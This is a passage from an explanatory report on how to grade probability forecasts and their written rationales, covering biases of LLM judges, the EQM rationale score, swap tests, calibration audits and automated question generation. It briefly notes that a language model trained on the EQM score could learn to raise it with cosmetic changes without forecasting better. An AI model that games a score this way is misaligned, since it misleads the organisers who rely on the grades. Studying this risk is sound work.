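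Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other answer in its own style. This should have removed the remaining clues, but the models preferred their own wrong answers more often than before. The researchers conclude that once the styles matched, each model chose the answer it agreed with.

Beliefs shared by the forecaster and the grader are a serious problem for forecasts, because a grader that scores by distance from its own probability rewards agreement. If a model forecasts 90% and another copy of it grades the forecast, the grader will probably start near 90% too. Hiding or editing the rationale can't remove a shared belief, so the organiser should use a grader from a different model family.

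### Length and formatting

Model judges differ too much in their response to length for one correction to suit them all. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was nearly three times as long but added no new facts. In others, one answer used headings, bullet points and similar formatting while the other was plain prose. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the model preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

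| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People mostly did not share the preference for formatting. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Newer models may do better. Professional formatting seldom fooled the 2026 judges that Yin and colleagues tested, but in that test one answer was right and the other wrong, so the judges could also choose by correctness.

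Soumik also compared ways to reduce these biases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No method reduced the length bias in every model. Soumik recommends removing differences in formatting before judging but doesn't test this. It still seems worth doing, since removing bold type and bullet points takes little away from a rationale.

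Length is harder to standardise because longer text sometimes contains more information. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete versions in 88% to 100% of cases. An organiser should therefore announce a word limit before forecasters write, rather than cut their text later, so that forecasters can decide what to leave out. A rated ACE tip of average length would fit within a 150-word limit.

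The organiser can also measure how much length affects a particular grader's grades. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes instructions for a model to lengthen a text by about 50% using only repetition and elaboration, with no new facts or arguments. If the organiser pads a random half of the rationales this way and the padded ones get better grades on average, the grader is rewarding length.

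### Rewriting rationales in one style

An organiser can go further and have a model rewrite every rationale in the same style. Another set of instructions in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* lets the model change word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but not facts, numbers, arguments or conclusions. The grader shouldn't do the rewriting, given what happened when judges paraphrased rival answers.

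In the main test of a uniform style, rewriting the answers corrected few of the judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined how well models grade real students' maths answers, which are often messier than model-written ones. The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format while keeping the reasoning. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them and gave the correct mark on only two.

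These were the judge's worst cases, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit for ordinary answers. But it suggests that neat prose won't much improve the grading if the judge can't follow the reasoning. Similarly, a uniform style might stop a grader from rewarding A's vivid writing, but it wouldn't help the grader notice that A had ignored the ways the bill could fail.

Rewriting can also remove useful information. In the ACE ratings study, extreme confidence was the best warning sign of a poor forecast, and a rewriter may remove that sign by turning "this bill will pass" into "the forecaster expects the bill to pass". The loss is smaller when the grader can see A's 90%, which shows the confidence directly. A grader who sees only the rationale would need the original wording, or a note that the forecaster treated the outcome as certain.

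### Passing on only the facts and sources

The most drastic version removes the argument and gives the grader only a list of facts with their sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides some support for this. Three models looked for errors in other models' writing, with and without the source material that the writing should have followed. In one collection of claims, the models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made much more difference there than the choice of model.

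When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source, it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

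A short list of numbered facts might therefore preserve most of what a forecast grader needs. But the comparison with grading summaries is imperfect, because a grader can check a summary for errors against its source but can't determine from a list of facts whether a bill will pass. The forecaster's reasoning may itself be valuable too, for example when it identifies a better set of past cases for estimating the base rate.

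A facts-only stage also lets the grader measure the rationale's influence more precisely. Suppose the grader goes from 60% to 70% after reading A's facts, then to 80% after reading the whole rationale. Half of the change came from A's argument and how A presented it. The grader can then examine that half more closely to see whether A pointed out a real connection between the facts or just made the outcome easier to imagine.

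A list of true facts can still mislead by omission. For example, a forecaster might name four members of parliament who support the bill and leave out five who oppose it. This is another reason for graders to research the question first, since they may then already know about the other five.

### Correct dissenters and mismatched numbers

The best argument against blind grading is that it can penalize a correct dissenter, as grading against a crowd median can. Suppose A's 90% is right because the party leaders have privately agreed to pass the bill. The first grade can't reflect this because the evidence is in the rationale, which the grader hasn't read yet. If the grader then reads about the agreement, confirms it and moves from 60% to 90%, A's penalty falls from 0.09 to zero, as it should.

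Defences against persuasion can also block good information. *Grounded but Not Immune* reports that simple measures stopped false notes from overturning as many correct verdicts, but also made the models reject notes that would have corrected their mistakes. A strict limit on how far graders may revise would probably have the same drawback.

Sending blind grades back to forecasters as feedback could be worse still. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the requirements the answers were supposed to meet. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas models that were simply told to revise reached 87%. A judge that doesn't know the requirements is more handicapped than one that lacks only a rationale, but a forecaster repeatedly told that 90% is too high may likewise abandon a correct forecast.

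How much a grader loses when the rationale is hidden depends on how often forecasters know something the grader can't find out independently. In a case described in *rTaste* (2026), the forecasters apparently had no such knowledge. AI agents designed small experiments based on a published paper and forecast the results. Another model forecast the same results after reading only that paper and the experiment plans. Their Brier scores differed by just 0.006, which could easily be chance. The average forecast of six such readers scored 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192.

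The agents had read and searched more widely than the readers, but this didn't measurably improve their forecasts. If this is true of most forecasting questions, graders lose little by not seeing the rationale at first. Political questions may be different, because an analyst can learn about a private agreement that no public document mentions. *rTaste* also didn't test whether seeing the agents' reasons would have improved the readers' forecasts.

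A grader who sees only the rationale or only the probability can't check whether the two agree, which helps somewhat in predicting accuracy. Suppose a forecaster misreads the question and enters 85% instead of 15%. Someone who reads only the rationale won't notice. A grader who sees only the number, and whose own estimate is 60%, gives it a penalty of 0.0625, the same as for any other 85%. The two-stage procedure reveals the mistake at the third step. The organiser should then ask the forecaster which number they meant, because the penalty for 15% would be 0.2025 and the grader shouldn't have to guess.

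## Scoring the rationale separately from the probability

A single overall mark would hide whether the probability or the rationale was good. Suppose a grader marks each out of 10 and averages the two. One forecaster gets 3 for the probability and 9 for the rationale, and another gets 9 and 3. Both end up with 6, although the first needs to rethink the probability and the second needs to explain it better.

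Recording two scores avoids this problem. The organiser can still combine them later, but couldn't recover them if only their average had been recorded. Once questions resolve, the organiser can compare each score with the outcomes to see how much weight it deserves.

If a reference forecast is available, the organiser might use the two scores like this:

| Probability | Rationale | What the organiser might do |
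|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | Sound | Use the forecast |
| Close to the reference | Weak | Use the number, but ask whether the forecaster copied it |
| Far from the reference | Sound | Look for evidence that the reference lacks |
| Far from the reference | Weak | Give the forecast little weight |

A single mark would make a well-informed dissenter look like a mediocre forecaster. Scoring the rationale and the probability separately lets the organiser see that the forecast deserves a closer look.

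The content of a rationale score should depend on its purpose. An organiser who wants to find weak forecasts needs only a single number that correlates with accuracy. Forecasters who want to improve need to know which of their habits lowered the score. Readers may want an explanation they can use, and the most useful explanation does not always accompany the most accurate probability.

### How the EQM score works

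The best-tested rationale score is the EQM score, which Karvetski and colleagues built from their sixty Explanation Quality Markers. They took the markers from forecasting training, earlier research on rationales and the psychology of judgment, and recorded in advance whether they expected each to accompany better or worse forecasts. For each marker, GPT-4o then gave a rationale 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. It scored a rationale on all sixty markers in one request, without worked examples. Scoring 55,463 rationales cost about $400, less than a cent each.

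The researchers dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. These included two habits that good forecasters might be expected to show: breaking a problem into smaller parts and assessing the reliability of a source. The remaining fifty go into a weighted sum:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅₀*x*₅₀

Each *x* is a marker's score, rescaled to show how far it is above or below average, and each *b* is a weight. The weights come from a LASSO regression, which looks for the weights that best predict accuracy on resolved questions but adds a penalty for their total size:

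prediction error + *λ*(|*b*₁| + … + |*b*₅₀|)

A larger *λ* sets more weights to exactly zero, which removes markers that add little to the others. For single forecasts, the researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and scored the rationales on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored the rationales for every question. A rationale's score therefore never depended on the outcome of its own question. For forecasters, they fitted a separate set of weights, using each person's average markers over a season.

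Nineteen markers kept a weight for single forecasts, and twenty did for forecasters. The table shows the most important ones. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so weights can be compared only within a column.

| Marker | What it detects | Weight for a forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The number fits the explanation | +0.023 | +0.046 |
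| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is called certain or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | The forecaster uses the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for one outcome only | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The number does not fit the explanation | −0.005 | −0.031 |
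| Inside View | No comparison with past cases | 0 | −0.027 |

Agreement between the probability and the rationale has the largest positive weight in both columns. Nearly every rationale agrees at least partly with its probability, so this marker is mainly useful for identifying the few that don't.

The score would probably favour adviser B over adviser A. If A's confident, one-sided story is one standard deviation above average on both Extreme Confidence and Confirmation Bias, it loses 0.029. Hedging also lowers B's score, because a marker for speculative words such as "could" and "might" has a weight of −0.007. If B is one standard deviation above average on that marker and the advisers are otherwise equal, B scores 0.022 higher than A.

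The EQM score doesn't measure the rationale alone, because GPT-4o also saw the probability. An organiser who wants two separate scores should remove the probability from the prompt and record separately whether the probability fits the rationale. The organiser would then need to refit the weights, and the new score would probably predict accuracy less well.

For teaching, the individual markers are more useful than the weights. Using past data to estimate a probability has a weight of only 0.001 in both columns, partly because other markers already capture much of what it would add, but that is no reason to stop teaching it. A teacher can point to a missing marker and ask, for example, how often parliament has passed similar bills. In a randomised part of the ACE tournament, training in probability led to more statistical reasoning and more factual rationales, which is some evidence that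 these habits can be taught.

Teachers also shouldn't assume that everything that sounds weak is a fault. Of the 36 markers clearly related to forecaster-level accuracy, 34 had the expected direction. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. The researchers expected this to go with poor accuracy, but forecasters who did it were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.12).

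### Why the score works best as a floor

In the first study by Karvetski and colleagues, the EQM score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. They calculated the second correlation from 1,770 season records of people who had forecast at least ten questions.

The correlation of 0.19 comes mostly from the worst rationales. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by EQM score. Accuracy relative to the crowd averaged −0.13 in the lowest group and −0.04 in the third lowest, which was already about the average for the whole sample. The table shows how much accuracy improved from the lowest to the highest group within each third:

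| | Lowest third of scores | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Forecasters | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.08 |

For single forecasts, an organiser should therefore set a minimum score and take a second look at any rationale below it. Differences above the minimum should have little effect on which forecast to trust. Rejecting the lowest-scoring ninth would raise the average accuracy of the remaining forecasts from about −0.04 to about −0.03. The gain is modest, but the check costs less than a cent per rationale and doesn't require choosing between good explanations.

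A forecast whose rationale falls below the floor can still be right, since a good forecaster may have written it in a hurry, so it makes sense to ask for a better explanation before rejecting the forecast. Short updates need different treatment. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times in the ACE data, and the researchers scored only each person's first rationale on a question, if it had at least ten words.

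The score still separates better forecasters from worse ones in the middle and highest thirds. It can rank forecasters roughly, though it is mostly useful for finding the weakest.

A floor also works only if scores don't change with the scoring method. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a marker was present, and using Gemini's scores instead changed the two correlations only slightly, to 0.15 and 0.54. But only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same when it scored the markers one at a time instead of all sixty together. An organiser who changes the prompt may therefore have to set a new floor.

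### Comparison with a forecaster's record

The second study compared the EQM score with other information an organiser might have. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one ACE season and tested them on the next, using 990 forecasters over three pairs of seasons. The table gives the average correlations with accuracy:

| Information | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| EQM score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
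| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of changes to forecasts (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text measures combined | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best guide to a forecaster, so an organiser with a good record of someone's past forecasts should rely on that first. The EQM score is more useful for newcomers, because it can give some information after a single rationale. It also did slightly better than past accuracy on single forecasts, probably because a person's record is the same for their careful and careless forecasts.

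The correlations for forecasters are higher partly because the study measured accuracy by multiplying each person's average accuracy by the share of questions they answered. Some people answered many questions every season and others only a few, which would raise the correlation between seasons even if skill were less stable.

The researchers also tested whether these indicators could improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept the best twenty or ten according to each indicator. Selecting people by their past accuracy or average EQM score gave the clearest improvements. Selecting forecasts by their own EQM scores did little, as one would expect from a score that mainly identifies weak forecasts. The effect was especially small when the crowd forecast was a median, which already limits the influence of a few very bad forecasts.

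In practice, selection by average EQM score may not work quite so well. The averages used rationales from the whole season, including some written after the forecasts that the researchers were selecting. A real organiser would have only the earlier rationales.

### Older measures based on words

Before language models could score whole arguments, researchers mostly counted words. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) presented the first systematic study of how forecasters' language relates to their skill. It used word lists from LIWC, a psychology program, among other measures, and reported that text alone could help identify skilled forecasters and accurate predictions. On the open forecasting site it studied, better forecasters used more tentative words such as "maybe", wrote more about the past, quoted more sources and preferred "I" to "they".

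These findings only partly held up in the larger datasets used in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022). One dataset came from a 2019 tournament with forecasters recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other from ACE. The correlation between tentative language and accuracy was 0.17 in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in ACE. Quotations and first-person pronouns were associated with accuracy in ACE but not in the 2019 tournament. In both datasets, better forecasts were associated with writing less about the future and more about the past.

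Two measures of reasoning did better. One was a program that looked for comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. For example, on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another instead considered how often such launches happen, noting that the last known one was in 2017. The other measure, dialectical complexity, was how far a rationale dealt with conflicting points of view, often using words such as "however".

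| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Forecasters' own reports of their reasoning were less informative. In the last ACE season, they could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Ticking it correlated at 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of their rationales.

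Karvetski and colleagues later combined 122 older measures into one score, using the method that produced the EQM score. The combined score correlated at 0.06 with forecast-level accuracy and 0.39 with forecaster-level accuracy, compared with 0.19 and 0.51 for the EQM score. The older measures are therefore a reasonable guide to which forecasters are accurate but nearly useless for judging single forecasts. Part of the EQM score's advantage may come from access to the probability.

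### Checking that the arguments support the number

An organiser can also make the forecaster's arguments explicit and check that they are consistent with the probability. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) gives a formal rule for this. Forecasters say whether they agree with arguments for and against an event, and a formula turns their answers into a strength between 0 and 1. The forecast must be above a chosen threshold if the strength is above 0.5, and below it if the strength is below 0.5. The threshold can be 50% or an outside estimate such as a market price.

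Suppose a forecaster agrees with two arguments that the bill will pass and one that it will fail. Each argument counts for 0.5, and extra arguments on the same side add less and less:

support = 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75
opposition = 0.5
strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625

With a threshold of 50%, this forecaster has to give the bill more than a 50% chance. Both A's 90% and B's 65% would satisfy the rule, because the rule depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

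The rule can also reject a correct dissenter. Suppose A knows that the party leaders have privately agreed to pass the bill, but accepts three minor arguments against it. The opposition is then 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which lowers the strength to about 0.31. A's 90% forecast fails the check even if the agreement is decisive, because the rule gives every argument A accepts the same weight.

Gorur and colleagues tested the rule on four language models, using 595 questions with 2,923 possible answers. The models forecast each answer and wrote one argument for it and one against it, and the researchers kept only the coherent forecasts. The last column follows from the rounded figures in the others:

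| Model | All forecasts right | Share kept | Kept forecasts right | Rejected forecasts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 55% | 80% | about 73% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 58% | 78% | about 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 44% | 82% | about 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 59% | 80% | about 53% |

The forecasts that passed were right more often, but the filter also rejected hundreds of correct forecasts. Generating more arguments let more forecasts pass for most of the models, but accuracy usually improved less.

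If each question had exactly one correct answer, about 80% of the 2,923 answers were wrong, so anyone who said no to every answer would have been about 80% accurate. This makes the accuracy figures less impressive. The filter may have helped mainly by removing mistaken forecasts of yes. The study also scored forecasts only as right or wrong, so it can't show whether the probabilities improved.

The evidence from people is weaker. At a London science festival in June 2024, visitors forecast three events, and the researchers compared the group averages with betting odds or a Metaculus forecast. When the filter used these outside forecasts as its threshold, all three averages moved closer to them. But this comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used the same outside forecasts to choose whom to keep and to measure improvement. After filtering, only six people remained on two of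 the questions.

A third test asked whether people follow the rule by themselves. Participants saw a fictional forecaster's arguments and prediction and said whether they agreed with the prediction. Among the 46 people who passed the attention checks, the results were:

| | People agreed with the prediction | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent under the rule | 44 | 12 |
| Incoherent under the rule | 76 | 52 |

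People accepted 79% of the predictions that the rule classed as coherent, but also 59% of those it classed as incoherent, so an organiser shouldn't expect readers to catch every mismatch between the arguments and the number. Some of these disagreements may be due to the rule, though. A third of the predictions were exactly 50%, which the rule rejects whenever the arguments lean even slightly to one side, and a cautious reader might reasonably accept them.

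### Usefulness to the reader

Some people who build forecasting systems argue that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more than the forecast itself. Tournaments usually have dozens of questions, so forecasters do best by getting each one roughly right and moving on. Their numbers are accurate, but they rarely write the detailed explanation that a decision-maker needs. A good explanation can also help with questions nobody has asked yet.

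B's forecast for the parliamentary bill shows the value of a model. B expects an 80% chance of a supportive successor if the opposition leader resigns, and gives the bill a 95% chance under a supportive successor and 70% under a hostile one. If the leader does resign, a reader who knows these figures can update B's 65% without asking B:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

A reader who saw only the 65% would know that the news was good for the bill but would not know that it justified 90%. The model would be useful even if B had some of the inputs wrong, because a reader with better information could change them.

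Usefulness to readers is a good reason to ask for rationales, but it is a different goal from accuracy. Most readers would value an explanation that sets out several scenarios or names the events that would change the forecast. The sixty EQM markers include both features, but neither received any weight in the EQM score. A forecaster who writes "I agree with my teammate" tells readers almost nothing, yet the marker for agreeing with a teammate has a positive weight, perhaps because good forecasters know when to trust a good team.

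A rationale's usefulness therefore deserves its own grade. A grader can check whether the rationale links its main facts to sources and whether a reader could change one assumption and work out the new probability. Readers' own ratings of usefulness are less reliable, since Schwartz and colleagues found almost no link between readers' ratings of ACE tips and whether the tips improved their forecasts.

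### What happens when forecasters write for the score

The EQM evidence comes from people who were not writing for the score. The ACE forecasters wrote their rationales years before EQM existed, and the researchers scored the Team Dynamics rationales only after the questions had resolved. Karvetski and colleagues also caution that people may leave out part of their reasoning or justify a forecast they have already made. The evidence is correlational too. Careful people may both write about base rates and forecast well, in which case adding a sentence about base rates won't improve a careless forecast.

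Many of the markers are easy to imitate. Forecaster A can change "will pass" to "is very likely to pass", mention a similar bill from the past and add a paragraph that begins with "however". The rationale may then score higher even though A's forecast is still 90%. A language model trained on the score could quickly learn to make such changes.

No published study appears to have rewarded forecasters, human or AI, for raising their EQM scores. The closest test is an experiment in the last ACE season. Some forecasters expected to be judged on how well their rationales followed the tournament's training checklist, others on accuracy, and others on both. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues report the length of the rationales and the forecasters' average accuracy, where higher is better:

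| Group, all with training | Average words | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals not judged on rationales | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Individuals judged on both | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| Individuals judged on rationales | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Teams not judged on rationales | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Teams judged on both | 68.4 | 0.22 |
| Teams judged on rationales | 73.2 | 0.18 |

People judged only on their rationales wrote over a third more than people not judged on them, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The small differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and the comparison includes only people who wrote enough rationales to analyse.

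The same study suggests that judging forecasters on their rationales weakened the link between good-looking reasoning and accuracy. The researchers estimated the separate effects of training and of being judged on rationales across all four seasons. Including the effect of longer text, both raised the comparison-class measure by about 0.04 and dialectical complexity by about 0.14. But training improved accuracy by 0.09, while being judged on rationales improved it by 0.04. Grading by the older text measures would have given both groups the same credit for these unequal gains in accuracy.

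These estimates are rough because the regression shrinks small effects and compares people from different seasons. The experiment was also a mild test, because the forecasters were trying to follow a checklist rather than raise a computer's score. Training a model directly on the markers could weaken the link much further.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence on accuracy in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, which analyses the accountability experiment. They found that holding forecasters accountable for outcomes had long-term benefits. An organiser can still show forecasters their rationale scores to help them improve, but should base rewards mainly on the accuracy of their probabilities.

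## Using resolved questions to test the graders and correct the grades

An organiser can't reward accuracy on a question until it resolves. In the meantime, the organiser can use older, resolved questions to check how far to trust a grader. This requires a record of each old forecast's probability and rationale, the grade it received before the outcome was known, a reference forecast from the same day, and the outcome.

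### Comparing past grades with outcomes

The audit starts by correlating the grades with the scores the forecasts later earned. Raw Brier scores are a poor choice for this because they depend on how hard the questions are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who correctly gives every event its base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A grader who is generous to forecasts on easy questions would therefore seem to recognise accuracy. Subtracting the reference forecast's Brier score on the same question removes most of this effect.

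The sign of trouble is a correlation near zero in a sample large enough to reveal a useful one. When the true correlation is small, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 1/√*n* for *n* independent forecasts, so a correlation of *r* is two standard errors from zero when *n* is about 4/*r*². The correlations from earlier studies give an idea of the numbers:

| Link between ratings and accuracy | Correlation | Sample needed |
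|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 816 forecasts |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.19 | 111 forecasts |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 25 forecasters |

An audit of 100 forecasts could easily fail to detect the skill of a grader as good as the Team Dynamics raters. The organiser should also sort the forecasts into thirds by grade, since a weak overall correlation may mean the grader can spot bad forecasts but can't rank the others.

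Next, the organiser correlates the grades with the length of the rationale and with stated confidence, measured as the distance of the probability from 50%. The organiser needs outcomes to interpret these correlations, though not to calculate them. The grader is flawed if a feature predicts the grades much better than it predicts the scores, as length did in ACE. Because a forecast of 95% is sometimes justified, a better test for confidence is whether grades rise as forecasts become more extreme than the reference, and whether those forecasts score worse than the reference.

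The third check compares calibration among high-graded and low-graded forecasts. Suppose the organiser collects 100 old forecasts of about 90%:

| Grade | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Below the median | 40 | 35 | 88% |

If the 60 high-graded forecasts had been calibrated, about 54 of the events would have happened, with a standard deviation of 2.3 if the events were independent. The actual count of 40 is far too low to be luck. This grader gave its highest grades to the overconfident forecasts. If both groups had been equally overconfident, the grader would only have failed to detect the overconfidence.

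A useful forecast can also look poorly calibrated in a small sample, so the organiser should look at Brier scores too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. But her squared errors add up to about 0.85, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.99.

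### The swap test

These correlations can't show what caused a grade. A grader may give long rationales high marks because they are long, or because the people who wrote them also found better evidence. To separate these explanations, the organiser can run a swap test, pairing the same probability with different rationales and the same rationale with different probabilities.

With advisers A and B, this produces four versions of the forecast. The organiser removes any mention of the probability from both rationales and has a different person, or a model in a new conversation, grade each version. Averaged over many such sets, the grades out of 10 might be:

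| | A's vivid story | B's hedged explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 65% | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Replacing B's explanation with A's story raises the grade by 1.5 marks when the forecast is 90% and by 1.0 when it is 65%, an average of 1.25. If the two rationales contain the same facts, the grader is rewarding the storytelling. If A's story contains facts that B's explanation lacks, A may deserve some of the difference, so it is best to have someone write both versions from the same list of facts. The extra half mark that the story adds at 90% may be a legitimate reward for a probability that fits its rationale.

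Raising the stated probability from 65% to 90% adds 0.75 marks on average. The grader may be rewarding confidence, or it may think the event is very likely. To find out which, the organiser can first ask the grader for its own probability, then attach several probabilities to the same rationale and see which gets the best mark. If a grader estimates 65% but gives its best mark to 80%, its bonus for confidence encourages forecasters to exaggerate by 15 percentage points.

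Repeating this with an event that the grader thinks has a 35% chance helps show which bias the grader has. A grader who likes confidence will prefer 20%, while one who just likes high numbers will prefer 50%. It is also a warning if the grade stays the same when the forecast changes from 90% to 10%, because the grader is then grading only the prose.

Nobody appears to have published a full swap test on forecasts. Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to copies of the same response, which is close to half of such a test. A swap test doesn't require outcomes, so an organiser can run it before hiring a grader.

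### Correcting the grades

An organiser who finds a fault can often correct for it without replacing the grader. If longer rationales get better grades but their forecasts are no more accurate, the organiser can predict each grade from length alone and subtract that prediction from the actual grade. If events happen 67% of the time when a high-graded forecast gives them 90%, a client should adjust the next such forecast to well below 90%. If the 67% comes from 60 forecasts, its standard error is about 6 points, so it is safer to adjust only part of the way to 67%.

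The organiser should also give grades less weight when they are poor predictors of forecast accuracy. These corrections work only while forecasters behave as they did on the resolved questions used in the audit, so the organiser has to repeat the audit once forecasters know how the grades work.

### How many questions are enough

The two advisers show how long it takes to expose an overconfident forecaster. The average gap between their Brier scores is 0.0625 in B's favour. On a single question the gap takes one of two values that are 0.5 apart, so its standard deviation is

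0.5 × √(0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.2385

Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2385/√*n*. The gap is two standard errors from zero when

√*n* = 2 × 0.2385 / 0.0625 ≈ 7.63

so *n* is about 58. Even then, the measured gap has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because it is about as likely to fall below its average as above it. For an 80% chance, the organiser needs about 118 questions.

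A's error of 25 percentage points is large. For an event with a true chance *q* and a forecaster who is wrong by *δ*, the same calculation against a perfect forecaster gives

*n* ≈ 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*δ*²

| Error, for a true chance of 65% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 58 |
| 10 points | 364 |
| 5 points | 1,456 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of ten on the same subject, and the score gaps within each group have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as high, so the organiser needs 163 questions instead of 58. If *every* pair of questions has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error cannot fall below √0.2 × 0.2385 ≈ 0.107. That is larger than the gap, so no number of questions would be enough.

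When questions are correlated, a gambler can also beat an honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 politics before the 2024 US presidential election, whose result affected many of the answers. Suppose each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first party will win and says 80% every time, for an expected score of 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler does worse on average (0.34), but in the half of cases where the first party wins, the gambler will almost always beat the honest forecaster on a long list of such questions.

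A grader who rewarded the gambler's confidence would then pass the audit for the wrong reason. As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates, so that one election can't decide the whole result.

### Producing the questions automatically

Writing hundreds of independent questions and resolving each one is expensive. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do both in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts.

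The researchers started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, plus explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. Agents with web access proposed questions and wrote precise resolution rules. Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, and all were due to resolve by the end of the year.

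Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each outcome, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent was added when they disagreed. A human expert then carefully resolved 100 of the questions and found four errors. From this sample, the researchers estimate that the agents resolve about 95% of questions correctly and that about 96% of the questions are well formed. By comparison, Metaculus has historically had to cancel about 8% of its questions. Outside forecasters reviewed a sample of 149 questions and called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed. Manual resolution took 13 minutes per question on average, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

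With this many questions, small differences become detectable. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149, compared with 0.155 for the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of random samples of the results. In a separate test on 500 questions, breaking each question into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132. Although this gap was larger, breaking questions down gave a better score in only 94.4% of samples, just short of the usual standard of evidence.

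Even a few wrong resolutions can distort an audit by making justified confidence look worse than it is. On events with a true chance of 90%, a forecaster who says 90% beats one who says 65% by an average of 0.0625 in Brier score, but the lead shrinks to 0.0425 if the resolver gets 5% of outcomes wrong. An organiser should therefore check a sample of resolutions by hand.

### When the answer leaks into the test

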